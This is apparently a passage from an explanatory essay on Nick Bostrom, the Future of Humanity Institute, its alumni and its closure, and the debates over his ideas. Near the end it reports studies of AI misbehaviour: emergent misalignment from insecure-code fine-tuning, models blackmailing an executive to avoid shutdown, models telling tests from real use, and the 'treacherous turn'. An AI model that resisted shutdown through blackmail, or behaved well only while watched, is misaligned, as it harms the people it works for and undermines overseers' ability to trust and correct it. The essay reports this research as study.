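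Shulman also wrote with Bostrom about digital minds, AI systems that might have interests. In a 2021 paper they considered "super-beneficiaries", which could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. A utilitarian might have to give such beings all resources. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that reserving a tiny share for humans would barely reduce total well-being and would leave humans vastly better off than if they got nothing. In 2022 they published a broader set of propositions on how people and digital minds might live together.

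Shulman was a research associate at FHI. *Carl Shulman*, an EA Forum biography from before FHI closed, also lists work for MIRI, 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy and the investment firm Clarium Capital. He later returned to finance as director of research at Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that Leopold Aschenbrenner built around the expectation of rapid AI progress, according to a *Fortune* profile of Aschenbrenner (Goldman, 2025). The fund then managed over $1.5 billion. By mid-2026 it managed more than $20 billion, but heavy losses forced it to sell most of its public holdings that summer. It still managed more than $10 billion in November, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026).

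### Owain Evans and Miles Brundage

Evans worked on one of FHI's established projects, surveying experts about when they expected advanced AI. Bostrom had helped run two earlier surveys. Katja Grace led a larger one with Evans, Dafoe and others, published in 2017, with 352 machine learning researchers responding. Their combined answers implied a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. The median respondent put a 5 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Later surveys have generally found shorter timelines.

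Evans then turned to the behaviour of language models. In 2021 he helped create TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The best model answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for humans. Larger models tended to do worse, probably because they were better at imitating human text, including its mistakes. Ough reports that major AI developers still use the test.

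By 2025 Evans was leading Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. That year Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on thousands of examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues named this "emergent misalignment". It did not appear when they trained the model on the same code as answers to requests for insecure examples to use in a class. The result supports Bostrom's general concern that designers may accidentally give an AI bad aims, though it came from experiments on existing models rather than from reasoning, as Bostrom had done, about what almost any goal-seeking system would do.

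Brundage came to FHI while doing a doctorate at Arizona State University. He was the lead author of a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, which grew out of a workshop FHI organised the year before. Its 26 authors included Evans, Dafoe and two future co-founders of Anthropic, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, but not Bostrom. They argued that AI would make some attacks cheaper and let more people carry them out. For example, a criminal could use AI to write a convincing fraudulent email to each victim. Sandberg notes that most of FHI's research concerned a different danger, AI systems causing harm without any human malice.

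Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024. While there, he led a 2020 paper on how AI developers could let outsiders check their safety claims, whose recommendations included third-party auditing. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of the leading AI developers.

### Allan Dafoe and the Centre for the Governance of AI

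Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who studied the causes of war, joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program. He and his colleagues thought a technical method for making AI safe might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to use it. Bostrom had discussed such problems in *Superintelligence*, and he and Dafoe later wrote a paper with Carrick Flynn on what policies for superintelligent AI should aim to achieve.

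Dafoe's 2018 research agenda gave the new field a plan, covering how AI was likely to develop, the politics of competition over it, and the institutions that an ideal system of governance would need. His team soon produced more specific work. Jeffrey Ding wrote a report on the country's AI capabilities that challenged several common beliefs about China's rivalry with the United States. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share any extraordinarily large future profits.

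The programme became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions. Dafoe moved to DeepMind that year, and Ben Garfinkel, another FHI researcher, took over the centre. By 2025 Dafoe was Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance.

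GovAI is probably the clearest case of Bostrom's institute creating something that outlasted it. GovAI started at FHI, which gave it much of its early staff and the use of the university's name. But Dafoe built the team and set its agenda, so he deserves much of the credit for its success.

### Selection or training?

Many other alumni stayed in the field. Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models, and led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator, became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Fin Moorhouse and Rose Hadshar now do research at Forethought, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse* and Forethought's *Rose Hadshar*.

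This is an impressive record for a small institute, but FHI chose people who already cared about its questions. Shulman was among those who urged Karnofsky to read "Astronomical Waste", years before publishing with Bostrom on AI races. According to *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, he was writing on the blog Overcoming Bias by December 2006. FHI had helped to start the blog only a month earlier, so he was part of Bostrom's wider circle almost from the beginning. Evans attended an FHI seminar with Bostrom in 2012, while still a doctoral student at MIT. Dafoe arrived as an established scholar, and Ord had co-founded Giving What We Can.

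The researchers also drew ideas and support from many sources besides Bostrom. Armstrong worked on corrigibility with MIRI and interruptible systems with DeepMind. Shulman had worked for several other organisations in the movement. Sandberg quotes a member of FHI who attributed its success to "having the right (rare) people" and a particular intellectual culture, rather than to any process that others could copy. If this is right, many of these people might have done good work elsewhere.

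But the researchers would have needed somewhere to do this work. When Armstrong took his post in 2011, hardly any institution would pay a researcher to work full-time on the dangers of advanced AI. Bostrom could offer a salary, colleagues and an Oxford affiliation, which also made the subject more respectable. By 2018 researchers had more options, so a job at FHI probably made less difference to the research scholars than it had to the early staff.

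Alumni mostly describe what the institute was like rather than how it changed their careers. Moorhouse told Ough that it was "a crazy and interesting thing to be part of". Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who arrived in 2019, felt grateful to have been among such thoughtful people. We can't tell from these tributes what either man would have done otherwise. There is better evidence of Bostrom's direct influence on research. He co-wrote papers with Ord, Armstrong, Shulman and Dafoe, and he encouraged his staff to study digital minds before many others took the subject seriously.

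FHI also tolerated disagreement with its director. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that much AI safety research focused too heavily on agents with their own goals. He expected a range of specialised AI services to provide many of the same benefits with less danger. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, was more critical, telling Ough that much of FHI's research was poor and possibly harmful to the understanding of global risk. She thinks researchers should study the institutions and incentives that create danger throughout society instead of sorting existential risks into separate types such as AI and pandemics.

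Ough concludes that without FHI the world would still have developed AI governance, but later and with fewer skilled people. That is a reasonable guess, but a firmer answer would require comparing the people FHI hired with similar candidates it narrowly turned down.

### Why FHI closed

The Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2020. Sandberg writes that FHI lost its lead researchers and many promising junior ones because of the freeze. By June 2022 it had shrunk to about its size in 2017. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, so the institute closed in April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

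FHI's staff had complained about Oxford's bureaucracy for years. One administrator counted 308 emails that it took to get one small grant into FHI's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. Early in the pandemic, FHI's Jan Kulveit led a successful forecasting project and found a donor to pay for its expansion. The university's rules made it too difficult to accept the money, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers.

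Oxford has said very little about the closure of FHI. In a statement to Ough, the university said it regularly reviews how best to organise its research and had decided to close the institute "after such consideration". It also acknowledged FHI's important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. He asked whether the 2023 controversy over an old email of his had played a part, and says he was told it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him, but nearly all the detailed accounts of the dispute come from FHI's side.

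Some of those accounts are critical of FHI. Sandberg admits that it "did not invest enough in university politics" and made serious missteps in dealing with other parts of Oxford. He also thinks it kept its informal structure too long as it grew. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" during his time there. When Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he wrote Bostrom a letter praising his intellectual leadership but criticizing him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bostrom considered the letter well-meant but said that it set FHI back by about a year after it reached the faculty.

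Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, said the faculty judged work by papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied related questions in a more conventional academic style, remained open in the same faculty after FHI closed. This suggests that the faculty objected mainly to how FHI operated rather than to its subject.

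Senior staff considered leaving the university or moving to the Faculty of Physics, and discussed hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff valued their connection with Oxford. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

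## What do critics and defenders say about his influence?

Most criticism of Bostrom concerns his ideas and their effects, rather than how he managed FHI. Critics object to his arithmetic, the origins of his values, the power of the small group around him, and the effect of *Superintelligence* on the companies that now build AI.

### The arithmetic

David Thorstad, a philosopher formerly at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing existential risk may not have the astronomical value Bostrom gives it, even if future lives matter as much as present ones. His reason is that people who survive one danger still have to survive all the later ones.

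Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. The expected value of the future is then 0.8v + 0.64v + 0.512v and so on, or 4v. Removing this century's risk entirely raises it to v + 0.8v + 0.64v and so on, or 5v. The gain is only v, the value of one century, and it would be the same if the constant risk were 2 per cent.

Bostrom's 2013 calculation multiplied a small reduction in existential risk by the number of lives that Earth could support over a billion years. This works if the reduction applies to the total risk over humanity's future, but nobody knows how to lower the risk that people will face a million years from now.

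The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about 999 more, so the future is worth 0.8 × 1,000v, or 800v. Removing this century's risk raises that to 1,000v, a gain of 200v. The gain is this large only if the risk falls soon. If the 20 per cent risk lasts for 20 centuries, removing this century's risk gains only about 4v, since humanity would probably die out in one of the other 19. The risk also has to fall very far, to about one in ten million per century for humanity to expect a billion more years.

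Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall so much. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but says little about how this would reduce the risk by that much. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later founded Situational Awareness, argued in 2020 that richer societies would spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who fear extinction mostly blame new technology. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but much less against a hostile AI that could follow the settlers.

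He leaves aside the possibility that matters most for Bostrom, that a well-designed superintelligence could itself end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the EA Forum, makes the related point that humanity may face the danger from superintelligence once, during the transition, rather than in every century.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that uncertainty is enough to support the conclusion. If there is a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10 per cent chance of surviving long enough to achieve it, the value of preventing extinction falls by a factor of 100. This makes little difference to someone who starts with 10⁵² possible lives. The same reasoning works with smaller numbers. If the danger in the example above has a 10 per cent chance of being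 temporary and a 90 per cent chance of being constant, the expected gain is 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × v, or about 21v.

A commenter on that post replied that the argument now needs the extra assumption that the technology threatening humanity could also remove nearly every other threat. Many people, including some funders, would find that less persuasive than the original case. In another forum discussion, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a participant complained that nobody had modelled how reducing near-term risk raises the chance of reaching lasting safety. Reducing that risk might only postpone extinction a little. Thorstad has therefore shown that the case for making existential risk the top priority depends on a forecast that Bostrom's original calculations left out, but he has not refuted Bostrom. He also accepts that some work on these risks may be worthwhile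 for people alive today.

### Transhumanism and the 1996 email

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, object to the values behind longtermism. They regard transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as one family of ideas, and coined the acronym TESCREAL for it. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human abilities and extend life.

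*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces her 2024 paper with Torres on why companies are trying to build AGI. Gebru and Torres trace much of the motivation to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that the movement's prejudices, including racism and ableism, remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm their systems do. They would prefer researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety tests.

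Bostrom's record offers some support for this charge. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. His 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic pressures", meaning a decline in intellectual talent if less gifted people have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to make the issue irrelevant. *Superintelligence* also discusses selecting embryos for intelligence.

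*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, replies that anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it with worse ones. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, also questions whether the label explains anything about Silicon Valley. The complaint about arbitrary grouping is weaker in Bostrom's case, since he belonged to several of these circles. But the argument of "Astronomical Waste" doesn't require anyone to alter human biology, and Parfit reached its central moral claim through different reasoning. Defenders of genetic selection also distinguish parents' free choices from the forced sterilisations of the eugenics movement. Critics answer that free choices can still reinforce prejudices about whose lives are worth having.

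The dispute turned to Bostrom personally when Torres found an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He said he liked the bluntness of the sentence and thought it was true. He denied disliking Black people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how he thought others would hear his claim. According to Ough, Bostrom says he apologised within 24 hours of sending the email.

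Bostrom learned that Torres was likely to publish the email and released it himself on 9 January 2023, with a new apology in which he "completely" repudiated it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare was unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity. He declined to say whether genes also contributed to differences between groups, because this was not his area of expertise.

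That last passage divided effective altruists. In *Nick Bostrom's apology for an old email*, a forum discussion, one reader thought Bostrom might still partly hold the old view and was mainly trying to limit the damage. *Does EA understand how to apologize for things* argued that people should judge an apology by how well it apologises, not by whether its scientific claims are accurate. But a Black commenter on *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's apology for an old email* said the episode had slightly raised his opinion of Bostrom, who had not pretended to hold more acceptable views.

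The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs much of the movement's community work, said that all people count equally and condemned Bostrom's words as "recklessly flawed and reprehensible". Its statement has a score of minus 14 on the EA Forum's page on Bostrom and drew 155 comments. A personal response by Habiba Banu has 226 points, and an anonymous call for Bostrom to resign as FHI's director has 77. These votes show that readers were split, but not exactly how, since some may have found CEA's statement too harsh and others too brief.

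Oxford suspended Bostrom during its investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues. According to the extract that Bostrom (2023) added to his statement, Oxford told him on 10 August 2023 that it did not consider him or his views racist and that it believed his apology was sincere. This finding was about Bostrom, so it doesn't settle the historical claim that Gebru and Torres make about longtermism.

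### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

Carla Zoe Cremer, who had been a research scholar at FHI, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that a "techno-utopian approach", which owes much to Bostrom, dominated the study of existential risk even though few people share its values.

Bostrom defines existential risk so broadly that he would count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity lived contentedly on Earth for a billion years but never reached technological maturity. Many people would disagree. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from disputed ideas about the best possible future, and to give the public more say in decisions about risk.

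They also thought that depending on a few like-minded funders discouraged dissent. In a post accompanying the paper, they wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish it and whether it would cost them funding. The field's thinkers and funders were closely connected. Beckstead, for example, moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, where he investigated FHI's grants.

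Defenders can point out that the field has supported its critics. The Global Priorities Institute employed Thorstad while he was attacking longtermism, and Open Philanthropy published its doubts about FHI. The person who started the forum discussion of Thorstad's work praised the institute for employing him, but saw little point in inviting serious criticism if people then mostly ignored it. Another participant replied that earlier work had already answered Thorstad's arguments.

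The greater democratic control that Cremer and Kemp propose might not produce more concern about extinction, because future generations cannot vote and elected governments often neglect them. Their stronger point is that researchers should not build contested values into the definition of what they are trying to measure.

Cremer has made a similar complaint about FHI's leadership, telling Ough that stubbornness may be a good quality in a philosopher but not in someone running an institute in a political environment. She has also called for studying the sources of danger. In Ough's example, factory farms make outbreaks of disease more likely, but people who work on existential risk promote better protective equipment. FHI usually answered that research on deep causes is legitimate but unlikely to bring quick results, particularly at a small institute.

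### Did *Superintelligence* encourage the race?

Some people who later built advanced AI admired Bostrom's book. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early the next year Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. In December 2015 Musk, Altman and several others founded OpenAI.

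Ough suggests that executives such as Altman might have been less alert to the power of AGI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In this way a warning could become a reason to build, since anyone who believes that the first superintelligence may control the future has a strong reason to want to build it. Yet Bostrom, Armstrong and Shulman had found in their 2013 model that an extra team can make a race more dangerous.

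None of this proves that the book led to OpenAI. Altman saw Google as the rival, and Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, six months before *Superintelligence* came out. Musk was also worried before the book was published. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology. Praise for a book doesn't show what its readers would have done without it, and *Superintelligence* may have made OpenAI's founders more careful.

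Bostrom told Ough that it was too early to judge FHI's overall effect, because each reaction to its work provokes further reactions. But he thought FHI had helped humanity deliberate about these questions sooner.

### The book's picture of AI

Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* before large language models existed. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, told Ough that AI now seems to be developing into many systems, rather than a single one that breaks out and takes over the world like the paperclip maximiser. Baum thought it "a little harsh" to call Bostrom's forecast a mistake, given how primitive AI was at the time, and said that AI might still develop towards a single dominant system.

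Other critics doubt that the orthogonality thesis helps much in predicting what goals trained AI systems will have. The thesis holds that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, but this does not show that training is likely to produce a dangerous one. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that the number of possible bad goals is not evidence of danger. The same reasoning would predict that neural networks merely memorise their training data and fail on new examples, but they generally do not.

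Language models also understand ordinary requests much better than the machines in Bostrom's examples appear to. He imagined an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. A modern chatbot can easily explain why nobody would want that. Bostrom anticipated this objection and wrote that a superintelligence might understand what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it.

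Defenders of the book can now cite experiments as well as arguments. These include the work of Betley, Evans and colleagues on emergent misalignment. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* also placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Some models attempted blackmail even when their assigned goal did not conflict with the company's plans, which resembles the self-preservation drive Bostrom predicted.

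The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This matters for what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and under observation but stops once it is strong enough to succeed.

Such findings support Bostrom's warnings about behaviour better than his account of its causes. Anthropic's researchers deliberately left the models few good options. A model might resort to blackmail because it has learned from stories about rogue AI, not because it has worked out that survival would serve a fixed goal. It may also recognise a test without planning to rebel later. The book seems to have prepared researchers to look for deception and resistance to shutdown, but it gave them a less accurate idea of how AI would be built.

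### Bostrom's recent position

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about how people might live if superintelligence goes well. Some readers took it as a sign of growing optimism, but he told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift in my thinking". He had written about the dangers first because they seemed more urgent.

His next major statement, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), surprised many people who had learned to fear AI from him. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure disease and reverse ageing.

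In his simplest model, people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of disaster is below about 97 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumed medical progress. If success extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the threshold would fall to about 33 per cent.

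Bostrom then allowed for the possibility that waiting would make AI safer. In most versions of the model, the best delay is no more than a few years, because a long wait is unnecessary if safety work progresses rapidly, and people die during the delay for little benefit if it progresses very slowly. He often found it best to develop AI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he summarised as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

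Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, headed its summary of Bostrom's paper with the words "so we should go for it". The mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among his main influences but criticized the paper. In *Full speed ahead*, he described it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Both descriptions go further than Bostrom did. He considered only the interests of people alive today and left future generations for later work. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stressed that other important factors would affect the best choice overall. He has since said that he does not consider the 97 per cent figure an acceptable level of risk, because the simple model leaves out matters such as who gains and who loses.

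The paper is also less of a reversal than it looks. Bostrom had already noted in "Astronomical Waste" that a person-affecting view gives people a reason to hurry, and in 2026 he worked out that point in detail. He has said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, though it might be part of a more complex ethics.

It is less clear whether Bostrom considers himself an effective altruist or a longtermist. He supplied longtermism with one of its main arguments, and FHI spent its last years in the same building as CEA. But when he complained to Ough about how widely Cotton-Barratt had shared his resignation letter, he attributed this to effective altruism's culture of extreme openness, which sounds more like an outsider than a member. He is also hard to classify as a strong longtermist because he is willing to reason from several moral views.
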